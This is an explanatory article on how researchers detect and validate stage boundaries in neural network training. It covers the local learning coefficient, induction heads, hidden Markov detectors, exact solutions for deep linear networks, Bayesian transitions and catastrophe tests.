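# How to Tell Whether a Detected Stage in Neural Network Training Is Real

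## What a stage boundary is and how one is detected

A neural network is trained through a long series of small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers often divide a training run into stages, which are stretches during which the network changes in one characteristic way. A stage boundary is the training step at which one stage ends and the next begins. Researchers infer these boundaries by measuring something at many points in the run, plotting the measurements as a curve, and applying a rule, called a detector, that turns the curve into a list of boundaries. A curve can turn for many reasons, only some of which relate to what the network has learned.

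### Training runs and what researchers save from them

The goal of training is to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network's predictions are bad. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes which way each parameter should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the parameters a little. The learning rate sets the size of the move. The batch size is the number of training sequences averaged into one update, so a larger batch gives a less noisy direction. Both can change during training. A learning-rate schedule usually raises the rate at the start (warmup) and then lowers it (decay).

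A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step. A random seed is the number that fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data, or both. Much work on stages uses Pythia, a public suite of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models were trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens each, with a learning rate that warms up and then declines along a cosine curve. Each run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step.

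Pythia's models are transformers, networks built around attention heads. At each token, an attention head copies information from some of the earlier tokens. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

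The best-known example of a stage boundary is the formation of induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form within a narrow window of training that coincides with a visible bump in the loss curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models they studied; before it, a model predicts from token frequencies and gains nothing from having seen a pair of tokens earlier in the text. Most changes are harder to see in the loss. Because the loss averages over many thousands of tokens, a new ability that matters for only a few of them barely moves it, so researchers look at other quantities.

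### The local learning coefficient

One such quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is near a parameter setting. A low value means the parameters can change in many directions without raising the loss.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take a parameter setting w₀ that is a local minimum, so that no nearby setting has a lower loss. Collect all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than a small amount ε, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero the volume shrinks too, according to

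V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the local multiplicity. When m is 1, the last factor drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of its minimum form a disc of area πε, so the exponent λ is 1 and halving ε halves the area. With a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving ε leaves 84 per cent of the area. Steepness doesn't affect λ, so 100w₁² + w₂² also gives 1. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, a parameter that enters as a square adds 1/2 to λ, one that enters as a fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused parameter adds nothing.

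Nobody can compute such a volume for a network with millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. Their estimator is

λ̂(w₀) = nβ · (average loss over sampled settings − loss at w₀),

where n is the number of training examples and β is an inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. The sampled settings w come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²). The second term in the exponent works as a leash, and γ sets its strength. If the surroundings of w₀ are highly degenerate, the sampler easily finds other settings with low loss, the difference in the bracket stays small, and so does the estimate. The sampler itself is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics: at each step it moves downhill on a small batch of data, adds a pull back towards w₀, and adds random noise.

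Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this estimator across whole training runs. For a two-layer language model with 3.4 million parameters, they ran 20 sampling chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Instead of using the theoretical default for β, they set the multiplier nβ to m/log m, where m is the sampler's batch size. With batches of 100, the multiplier is about 22, so if the sampled parameter settings have a loss that is on average 0.5 higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is about 11. They also reused random noise across checkpoints, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.

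Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks and for which theory gives the true LLC. The estimates matched the true values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima that ordinary training had found. For realistic networks the true LLC is not known, so they rely on comparing estimates obtained under the same conditions.

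Stage detection applies the method to checkpoints from the middle of training, which are generally not local minima, although the definition above covers only minima. The formula still returns a number. Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that the number makes sense, since a sampler that starts on a slope might be expected to slide down it. They report stable estimates when the sampler is held strongly enough near its starting point, but leave the theory as an open problem. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that at points with higher loss, a badly chosen step size let the sampler escape to a different state with lower loss. They discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Such an escape lowers the average in the bracket, so the estimated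 LLC falls, possibly below zero, even though the network has not changed.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the term that keeps the sampler near the checkpoint as an "ad-hoc localizing term". It proposes measuring volume with a different loss function, the divergence between the altered network's outputs and the original's. Every checkpoint minimizes this divergence by construction. Until someone supplies the missing theory, an LLC curve over training is best treated as an empirical measurement that depends on its sampler settings.

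### From a curve to a list of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus of the LLC curve, the brief pauses before and after a rise or fall. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where a learner with n samples concentrates its belief on the region of parameter space with the smallest n · loss + λ · log n, where λ is the LLC. With few samples, a degenerate region can minimize this sum despite a mediocre loss. As n grows, the loss term comes to dominate, and at some critical n the belief jumps to a region with a lower loss and a higher LLC, then stays there until the next jump. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues say the connection between the two remains to be understood, so the argument motivates the rule but doesn't prove it.

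The procedure itself has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints. The language-model run saved one every 10 steps, and most of the analysis used every tenth of those.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates. This is a statistical method that draws a smooth curve through noisy points on the assumption that neighbouring points have similar values.
3. Compute the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of training time, log t.
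4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero.

The last step is easy at a peak or a trough, because the slope changes sign there. But a curve can also flatten partway up a climb without its slope reaching zero. For these cases, Hoogland and colleagues accept a checkpoint as a boundary if the absolute slope is below a set tolerance and at a local minimum. Without the second condition, one flat stretch could produce several adjacent boundaries. The procedure yields five stages for the two-layer language model.

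They list four choices that affect the result: how far apart the checkpoints are, how heavy the smoothing is, which time axis (t or log t) the slope refers to, and how large the tolerance is. Once someone has made these choices, the procedure is repeatable because it needs no further human judgement, but its result still depends on the judgement used to make them.

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely any detector can locate a stage boundary. A Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,190 to step 2,380 and contain only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. Coarse spacing can also make two events look like one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the formation of induction heads with that of attention sinks, a pattern in which heads direct most of their attention to the first token. In models from the DCLM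 family, the two events lie 10 to 20 times apart in tokens. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, both first appear at about 6 billion tokens because their onsets are closer together than the checkpoints examined.

Too little smoothing leaves wiggles in the curve, each with a peak and a trough where the slope is zero, while too much removes short pauses that may be real. Late in the language-model run, the estimates become so noisy that Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra subdivisions the procedure suggests there.

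### Why the time axis matters

The choice between t and log t looks cosmetic, and for part of the procedure it is. By the chain rule,

dλ̂/d(log t) = t · dλ̂/dt.

Since t is positive, one side of the equation is zero exactly when the other is, so peaks, troughs and perfectly flat spots land at the same step on either axis. Near-plateaus can land at different steps, because the tolerance applies to the size of the slope, and the factor t scales the slope differently at each step.

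The table gives the slope of an invented LLC curve that climbs with two pauses and peaks at step 20,000. The slope is shown at eight checkpoints, first per thousand steps and then per unit of natural log t. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Thousands of steps, t | Slope by t | Slope by log t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 4.80 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
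| 9 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 7.20 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the detector differentiates by t with a tolerance of 0.4, it marks boundaries at steps 10,000 and 20,000. When it differentiates by log t with a tolerance of 2, it marks steps 2,000 and 20,000. Raising the log t tolerance to 3.5 adds a third boundary at step 9,000. All three settings detect the peak at step 20,000. Only the two log t settings detect the early pause at step 2,000, and the later pause is placed at step 10,000, placed at step 9,000 or missed, depending on the setting.

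The absolute slope on the log axis is the absolute slope on the plain axis multiplied by the step t. Because t grows during training, the flattest point of a pause always falls somewhat earlier on the log axis than on the plain axis. If the pause is shallow enough, the absolute log slope has no local minimum there. A fixed tolerance on the log slope is equivalent to a tolerance on the plain slope that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so it becomes stricter as training goes on.

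The log axis is still useful because the LLC, like the loss, changes less and less as training progresses. On a linear axis, most of the second half of a run can look like one long plateau. But the choice of axis affects the results, and a boundary at a true peak or trough is more reliable than one that depends on a tolerance.

### Two other detectors

Hidden Markov models can find stages without the LLC. In such a model, each observation comes from one of a small number of unseen states, and the system occasionally switches between them. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compute 14 summary statistics of the network's weights at each checkpoint, including their norms, means and variances. They rescale each statistic to mean zero and standard deviation one, and fit a single hidden Markov model to the sequences from many seeds (40 runs in most of their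 experiments). To choose the number of states, they hold out a fifth of the runs and minimise the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with better fit and rises with complexity. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state, and a boundary falls wherever the state changes. Van der Wal and colleagues later fitted such models to Pythia.

This detector needs no advance knowledge of what the network will learn, but it can divide a smooth process into separate stages. When Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 dataset, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order, the norms of the weights rose at every transition, and the transitions looked much alike. Each state has a fixed average for each statistic, so the detector needs several states in a row to describe steady growth. Some of its boundaries may therefore reflect only how large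 the weights have become.

A narrower method detects the onset of one known change. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, track a prefix-matching score. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measure how strongly a head attends from each token in the repeat to the token that followed it in the original. They fit three connected straight lines to the score over time, one for the initial flat stretch, one for the climb and one for the final levelling-off. They take the first knot, where the flat stretch meets the climb, as the point when induction heads emerge.

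Other researchers have used the point of steepest slope or the first crossing of a threshold. Even on clean data, the rules can date the same event to different steps. For example, a score might leave zero at step 1,000, climb fastest at step 2,000 and pass a threshold of 0.8 at step 2,600. A three-line fit also returns a first knot for a curve with no event, so researchers need to check separately that an event occurred. Aoyama and colleagues did this by simulating random attention. They excluded models that could see only 4, 8 or 16 tokens at a time because those models' scores never rose above what chance could produce.

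### What a boundary claim asserts

A stage boundary lies at a given training step if three things are true: the measured curve turned there, the learned solution changed there, and learning, rather than the schedule, caused the change. The learned solution is what the network computes and the internal mechanism it uses to compute it. Each condition can fail even when the ones before it hold.

Whether the curve turned is a statistical question. The turn has to be larger than the measurement noise and still appear under reasonable changes in smoothing, spacing, time axis and tolerance. A turn in the LLC also requires a check that the sampler did not escape the neighborhood it was meant to sample.

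Showing that the solution changed requires evidence from outside the curve, and the network can change even while the curve is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers whose performance on algorithmic tasks stays level for a long time and then suddenly jumps. During the plateau, the network often develops an interpretable partial solution. A detector that used only performance would date the change to the jump and miss the earlier part of it. For the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues compared the boundaries with separate measures of behaviour and structure and found that most of the stages coincide with recognisable changes. They claimed in the preprint's title that degeneracy drives development, but in the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), they more cautiously describe "suggestive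 evidence" that the two are linked.

The schedule matters because training settings can change the measured quantities. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches gave a lower LLC. Changing the learning rate midway through a run might therefore change the shape of its LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model with a constant learning rate and batch size, so this concern doesn't apply to that run. The learning rate for their second model, a small transformer trained on regression problems, rose for the first half of its 500,000 steps and fell for the second.

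A schedule can be involved in a boundary in three ways, and they have very different implications.

A **schedule artefact** is a boundary in a measured curve caused by a schedule change while the learned solution stays the same. Suppose a network has one parameter w, a loss of w²/2, and gradients with random noise of variance 1. The noise keeps w hovering around the minimum at w = 0, with an average loss of η/(4 − 2η), where η is the learning rate. The average loss is about 0.056 at a rate of 0.2 and about 0.005 at a rate of 0.02. Cutting the rate from 0.2 to 0.02 mid-run therefore makes the loss drop sharply, creating a turning point that a detector would find, even though w hovers around 0 throughout.

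A **schedule-triggered change** is a real change in the learned solution that would not have happened under another schedule. In the ResNet18 experiments, the networks with higher learning rates had better test accuracy and a lower LLC, so they had learned something different. If a schedule raised the learning rate partway through training and moved a network from one kind of solution to the other, the boundary would mark a real change that would not occur in a run at the original rate.

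A **schedule-shifted change** is a real change that happens under many schedules, at a step that depends on the schedule. The formation of induction heads shifts this way with batch size. Aoyama and colleagues saw the heads form at every batch size they tried from 4 to 512, and found that the number of updates before they emerge falls roughly as the batch size to the power 0.37. By that formula, with a batch eight times larger, the heads emerge after 2.2 times fewer updates but 3.7 times as many tokens. Because the step at which they emerge depends partly on the training recipe, it does not carry over to a run with another batch size.

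## What ground truth for a stage could mean

To check whether a detector has put a stage boundary in the right place, we need an independent idea of where it belongs. Developmental psychologists faced this problem well before machine-learning researchers did. *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) opens with a question that the psychologist Kurt Fischer had asked nine years earlier: if researchers came across a genuine stage in a child's development, how would they know what they had found?

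Researchers have four main options for defining ground truth for a stage in neural network training. They can study a network whose whole course of training follows from an equation. They can design a task whose partial solutions they already know. They can define a transition within a theory and then look for it. Or they can give up on finding a true boundary and test whether dividing the run into stages helps predict anything. These options sometimes give different answers, even for networks with a handful of parameters.

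### Networks with an exact solution

A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but using several changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the full course of training for such a network with one hidden layer.

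Their method splits the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data. Let a be the strength that the network has learned so far. It is the product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out of it, so if both weights equal w, then a = w². Gradient descent on the error (s − a)²/2 changes each weight at the rate τ dw/dt = w(s − a). Since da/dt = 2w · dw/dt, it follows that

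τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The constant τ is the reciprocal of the learning rate, so a schedule would stretch or squeeze the time axis. Growth is slow at first because a is nearly zero, and slow at the end because s − a is nearly zero. From a starting value a₀, the learned strength follows an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · exp(−2st/τ)).

The network has learned half of the mode when the denominator equals 2. Solving for the time gives

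t½ = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach the half-way point at about 1.04τ, 1.90τ and 3.45τ, so the loss falls in three bursts. Between bursts the network is close to a saddle point, a parameter setting where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. This network's saddle points are the settings that capture some modes and nothing of the others.

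A researcher can run a detector on the checkpoints of such a network and compare its boundaries with the known times. The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a small learning rate, and starting weights that keep the modes separate. Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximates linear networks with small random starting weights, and a network with a nonlinear step on the same task, though they expect the nonlinear result to depend on the problem. No useful language model is linear, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats deep linear networks only as a model of how depth affects the course of learning.

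Another objection is that the equation determines the curve but not the number of stages. Each mode rises smoothly, taking about 2.2τ/s to go from 10 to 90 per cent. If two modes have similar strengths, their rises overlap. The table covers networks with one mode of strength 2 and a weaker second mode of varying strength, both starting from 0.001. For each pair, it gives the half-way times and how far the rate of loss reduction dips between the two bursts, as a share of its second peak.

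| Strength of the weaker mode | Half-way time, stronger mode | Half-way time, weaker mode | Dip between bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90τ | 6.21τ | 71% |
| 1.0 | 1.90τ | 3.45τ | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1.90τ | 2.95τ | none |
| 1.8 | 1.90τ | 2.08τ | none |

At strengths 2 and 1.2, the half-way points are more than τ apart, yet the loss falls in one burst with a long tail. Someone who recorded each mode separately would see two changes. At strengths 2 and 1, the loss slows down between the modes, but modest measurement noise would hide a 10 per cent dip.

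The starting weights matter just as much. If a₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half-way at 0.46τ, 0.74τ and 1.10τ, and the three bursts merge into one, even though the data and the final solution are the same. Shrinking a₀ moves the half-way points further apart without changing how long each rise takes, so cleanly separate stages are a limiting case that real networks approach to varying degrees.

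Saddle points can still define stages where nobody has an exact solution. *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* (Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe, 2025) trained mice to lick a water spout in one of two zones of a virtual corridor. The mice first licked everywhere, then in both zones, then in the near zone first and in the far zone only if they had not yet had a reward. Finally they followed a pattern on the wall that showed which zone would give the reward. A small network with a nonlinear hidden layer went through the same four strategies. To find the transitions, the researchers tracked the squared size of the gradient, which falls as the network approaches a saddle and rises as it escapes.

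Under slow gradient descent, this quantity is proportional to how fast the loss falls, so it misses what the loss misses in the table. The strategies also depended on how the researchers coded the inputs. The network licked everywhere only because they had given it an input that was always on, and the third strategy needed an input that recorded whether a reward had already come.

### Tasks with known partial solutions

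Designers can also build the partial solutions into the task on purpose. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) does this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Each training sequence comes from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so the network can't memorise them and has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

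There are three natural ways to predict the next token. A uniform strategy gives every token the same probability, a unigram strategy uses how often each token has occurred so far, and a bigram strategy uses how often each token has followed the current one. Suppose the only tokens are A and B, and the sequence so far is A B A B A B A. The uniform strategy gives B a probability of 1/2. The unigram strategy gives it 3/7, because three of the seven tokens are B. The bigram strategy gives it (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5, which is the best estimate under the task's prior when B has followed A three times out of three.

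Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with two or three tokens. They measured how far the network's predictions were from each strategy's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The loss dropped quickly to the level of the unigram strategy, stayed there for a long time, then dropped again to nearly the best possible value. During the second drop, the predictions moved away from the unigram strategy and towards the bigram one. The attention patterns changed accordingly, and by the end the first layer attended to the previous token and the second layer to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. In a version where each token depends on the previous two, the network went through four stages instead of three.

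With this ground truth, a boundary falls where the network's closest strategy changes, and each stage has a name that doesn't come from the detector.

Some theory also helps explain the plateaus. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied the general task in which a token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens. The gradient of the loss is an average of the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the sensitivity of the log prediction to each parameter. If that sensitivity depends only on the chain and the last few tokens, and the prediction is exactly right given only those tokens, then the remaining errors average out to zero, and so does the gradient. Varre and colleagues constructed such parameter settings for every shorter-memory strategy in a simplified two-layer transformer. The gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely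 long sequences and infinitely large weights, so they call the settings near-stationary.

But a near-stationary point slows training only if training passes near it, and Edelman and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen. When they changed the data so that token frequencies carried no information, transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau. A simplified model trained on the original data went almost straight to the bigram strategy, although it could represent the unigram one. So the designers build the strategies into the task, but which ones a network passes through depends on the architecture and the data. Because the order was found in a particular setup, a researcher who uses the task to test a detector has to measure the distances again for each new network.

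The labels can also miss real internal changes that don't correspond to any strategy on the list. Shortly before the second drop, for example, the first layer developed a bias towards looking back an odd number of tokens, although only the immediately preceding token is useful. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out two further limits of the original study, which assumed unlimited data and didn't test whether the solution still works when the distribution of chains changes.

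### Transitions in Bayesian theory

The Bayesian argument behind the LLC detector comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with degenerate parameters. In this theory, a transition has an exact definition. Take a region W of parameter space, a prior φ(w) over parameters, and n training examples with average loss L(w). The free energy of the region is

F(W) = −log ∫ exp(−n · L(w)) φ(w) dw,

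with the integral running over W. A low free energy means that the Bayesian learner puts much of its belief in the region. For large n, it comes down to the sum behind the LLC detector plus a constant,

F(W) ≈ n · L + λ · log n + c,

where L and λ belong to the region's lowest-loss point and c collects the prior and the smaller terms. A Bayesian transition happens at the sample size where one region's free energy drops below another's.

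Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but an LLC 5 higher, and both have the same c. B becomes more probable than A when 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, which happens near n = 4,170, where both sides are about 41.7. Even this jump is spread over about 680 samples, with the odds moving from about 20 to 1 in favour of A at 3,825 samples to 20 to 1 in favour of B at about 4,505.

Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the formula on a case where they could derive the loss and the LLC of the competing solutions exactly. The network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* compresses six inputs into two dimensions, and its solutions look like polygons with one corner for each input represented. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.04819 and raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5. The constant terms are not well understood, so Chen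 and colleagues assumed that the difference between them comes mainly from the prior, which gives a difference of about 2.75. The formula then predicts a crossover at n = 601. When they sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the hexagon became dominant between n = 600 and n = 700. The assumption matters a good deal at this sample size, because omitting the constant would lower the prediction to about 445.

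That match is impressive, but it is about Bayesian inference. When they trained the same network by gradient descent, they never saw the pentagon turn into the hexagon. They conclude that Bayesian transitions and training transitions need not be connected.

In the formula, n is the number of training examples, and it sets how much the evidence counts relative to the prior. It doesn't measure training time. In their main training experiments, n stayed at 1,000 while the network took 225,000 steps (4,500 passes through the data in batches of 20). A Bayesian learner with more data reweighs all of parameter space, however far apart the regions lie. Gradient descent moves a single parameter setting a little at a time, so a ridge of high loss can keep it from a better region indefinitely. Training on fresh data at every step would make the number of examples seen grow with the step count, but it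 wouldn't remove the ridge.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. If this is true, we could use the theory to work out which changes are possible, though not when they happen. In the toy network, their analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the observed transitions. For those two, the Bayesian transitions would occur at sample sizes too small for the formula to be reliable.

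The LLC detector of Hoogland and colleagues also counts stretches in which the LLC falls as stages, which does not fit the hypothesis well. If a new region has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the main terms of the formula favour it at every sample size, so there is no crossover. Hoogland and colleagues allow that the smaller terms may play a role, but the main argument behind their rule covers only rises in the LLC.

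### Bifurcations and catastrophe tests

Another theoretical definition comes from dynamical systems theory, where a bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of a system's resting states as some outside condition varies. Hoogland and colleagues cite bifurcation theory as a second motivation for their work, but it mainly concerns degeneracy at the boundary between stages, while they follow how degeneracy changes over a stage.

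Catastrophe theory classifies the simplest ways in which resting states can appear and vanish. Van der Maas and Molenaar used its best-known case, the cusp. A system has a state Z and settles at a low point of

V(Z) = Z⁴/4 − YZ²/2 − XZ,

where X and Y are control variables, the outside conditions. The low points are among the solutions of Z³ − YZ − X = 0. Fix Y at 3 and raise X slowly from −3. The state creeps upward until X reaches 2 and Z reaches −1. There the low point disappears and the state jumps to Z = 2. If X now falls again, the state doesn't jump back at 2. It stays on the upper branch until X reaches −2. This dependence on direction is called hysteresis. With Y fixed at −3 there is only ever one resting state, and Z follows X smoothly both ways.

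The model is meant to separate a true jump from a fast but continuous change, which can look identical in noisy data. Van der Maas and Molenaar adopted eight signs, called catastrophe flags, from the physicist Robert Gilmore. They include the sudden jump itself, scores that cluster around two values with few in between, hysteresis, slower recovery from small disturbances, and unusually high variance close to the transition. Two clusters of scores are weak evidence on their own, because a fast continuous change also leaves few individuals in the middle, so Van der Maas and Molenaar want several flags together. They also require that the control variables change continuously, because a jump caused by a sudden change in conditions isn't evidence of a reorganisation within the system.

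Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests of this kind to neural networks. They repeated earlier simulations in which a small network learns to predict which side of a balance scale will go down, a task on which children seem to move from one rule to the next. Hoogland and colleagues correctly cite the paper to show that the idea of stages in neural networks is decades old, but the paper found no evidence of stage transitions.

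Young children go by the number of weights on the scale (Rule I), and somewhat older ones also consider distance when the weights are equal (Rule II). Brenda Jansen and van der Maas tested 314 children with a series of problems in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank again. About 2 per cent of the children showed hysteresis. They began to use distance once the difference was large and kept using it after the difference fell below the point where they had started. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, gave the same problems to the original network and found no hysteresis in 560 test sessions. The network couldn't have shown any, because its connection weights were frozen during the test, so the order of the problems couldn't affect its answers.

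They then added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance during the test. The new version showed hysteresis in 2 per cent of 1,680 sessions and sudden jumps in another 5 per cent. Most of its improvements were small and graded, so they argue that a continuous process can produce the flags. A defender of catastrophe theory could reply that the added feedback gives the network two resting states during a test session. But that would describe how the network behaves when tested, not whether it had learned in jumps. In a retrospective hosted by the Santa Fe Institute, van der Maas writes that he believes he clarified what a transition is, but that it is debatable whether he proved the stage theory.

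The control variable is the hardest requirement for training curves to meet. Time doesn't count as a control variable in the cusp model, and training steps can't run backwards, so a plot of a measurement against steps can't show hysteresis. Edelman and colleagues had a suitable variable, since they could smoothly change how informative the token frequencies were, but they trained separate networks at each setting. A hysteresis test would raise and then lower the setting while training a single network.

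The definitions also disagree sharply about deep linear networks, the textbook example of stages. The loss landscape stays fixed while the network passes one saddle after another, and no resting state appears or vanishes. If someone slowly varied a mode's strength s between 1 and 4, the learned strength would follow it smoothly in both directions. Under catastrophe theory, each burst of learning would therefore count as a fast continuous change.

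### Are stages found or imposed?

This disagreement suggests a more modest standard. A division into stages could be a description, useful to the extent that it predicts something the detector didn't use. Hoogland and colleagues reason this way when they cite their separate measures of structure and behaviour as evidence that the division is meaningful.

Almost any division of a training run looks useful, even if the run has no stages. If a score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during training, dividing the run into five equal parts and predicting the average score of each part accounts for 96 per cent of the variance. The same division will do as well on any repeat of the run. A straight line accounts for all of the variance with only two parameters. A fair test therefore has to compare the stages with a smooth model, and the stages have to predict better on data not used to draw the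 boundaries.

The hidden Markov detector lacks such a competitor, because it chooses only between different numbers of states and always needs several to fit steady growth. Hidden Markov models can do better. Speekenbrink, a psychologist at University College London, uses constrained versions to test for two clusters, hysteresis and divergence, another catastrophe flag in which a tiny initial difference leads to very different states. Paths of a network's outputs, plotted along their main directions of variation, need similar care, because a random walk plotted this way also traces curves with sharp turns.

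Most of the definitions allow the answer "no stages". The loss curve of the linear network with a₀ = 0.1 gives this answer. The Bayesian formula gives it for two regions when one of them has the lower loss, LLC and constant term. Raijmakers and colleagues got it from their catastrophe tests. Labelling each checkpoint by its closest known strategy is less flexible. It can show that training skipped the unigram stage, but because every checkpoint gets a label, it will divide even a perfectly gradual shift from uniform to bigram predictions into two stages.

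People who think stages are imposed can point to the choices of measurement, resolution and starting weights. Edelman and colleagues cite a warning that apparent jumps in deep learning can turn out to be continuous when measured differently. People who think stages are found can answer that the saddle points are in the equations whether or not anyone looks for them, and that the loss at the plateau in the Markov-chain task matches that of a strategy the researchers wrote down separately.

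Both are right about different things. The partial solutions exist, but the number of stages depends on how long the network stays near each one compared with how long it takes to move on. Modes of strength 2 and 1.8 reach their halfway points 0.18τ apart, while each takes more than 1τ to rise, so calling them two stages of training would be hard to justify. Schapiro and McClelland similarly hold that rules describe children's behaviour fairly well because children spend most of their time between transitions, but that it doesn't follow that the underlying knowledge consists of rules.

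### What carries over to large language models

We have no equation for how a large language model trains, and ordinary text isn't designed to make it learn things in a known order. Its loss doesn't go through a series of plateaus and its gradient never comes close to zero, so training doesn't pass close to saddle points of the overall loss. The model might still be near a saddle point of the loss on some part of its data, but that is still a working hypothesis.

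The Bayesian definition is only partly usable. Researchers can measure the loss and estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, but they don't know which regions of parameter space are competing or what the constant terms are. In principle, they could run catastrophe tests by training many small language models, or by slowly changing one model's training data mixture in one direction and then back. This would be very expensive for a model with billions of parameters.

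Anyone with saved checkpoints can test the remaining standard, usefulness. It is the weakest of the standards, because a boundary can help with prediction even if the learned solution did not change there. To check whether the solution changed, researchers compare boundaries with mechanisms they already understand, such as induction heads.

The small networks are still useful for calibrating detectors, especially in pairs where only one member has the stages. A detector should separate the three modes of a linear network initialized at 0.001 and report a single descent when the same network is initialized at 0.1. It should find the unigram plateau in the Markov-chain task, but not when token frequencies carry no information. A detector that reports the same boundaries in both members of a pair is responding to something other than the stages. Passing these tests only shows that a detector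 works where plateaus are long and solutions are few, and language-model training meets neither condition.

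## Agreement in time with a known mechanism

When a detector places a stage boundary at the step where induction heads form, it is natural to conclude that the boundary is real. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A detector that uses no information about mechanisms places a boundary at some training step.
2. A separate measurement shows a known mechanism appearing at about the same step.
3. So the boundary marks the appearance of that mechanism.

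The conclusion also assumes that matches this close are rare between unrelated curves, and that nothing else, such as a change in the learning rate, moved both curves at once. In the most detailed case of this kind, Hoogland and colleagues compared LLC boundaries with separate measurements in two small transformers.

### The language model

The two-layer language model was trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The learning rate stayed at 0.001 and the batch size at 100, so a change in the training schedule can't have caused both the detected stage and the appearance of the mechanism.

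| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change found by other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Forms previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Forms induction heads |
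| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

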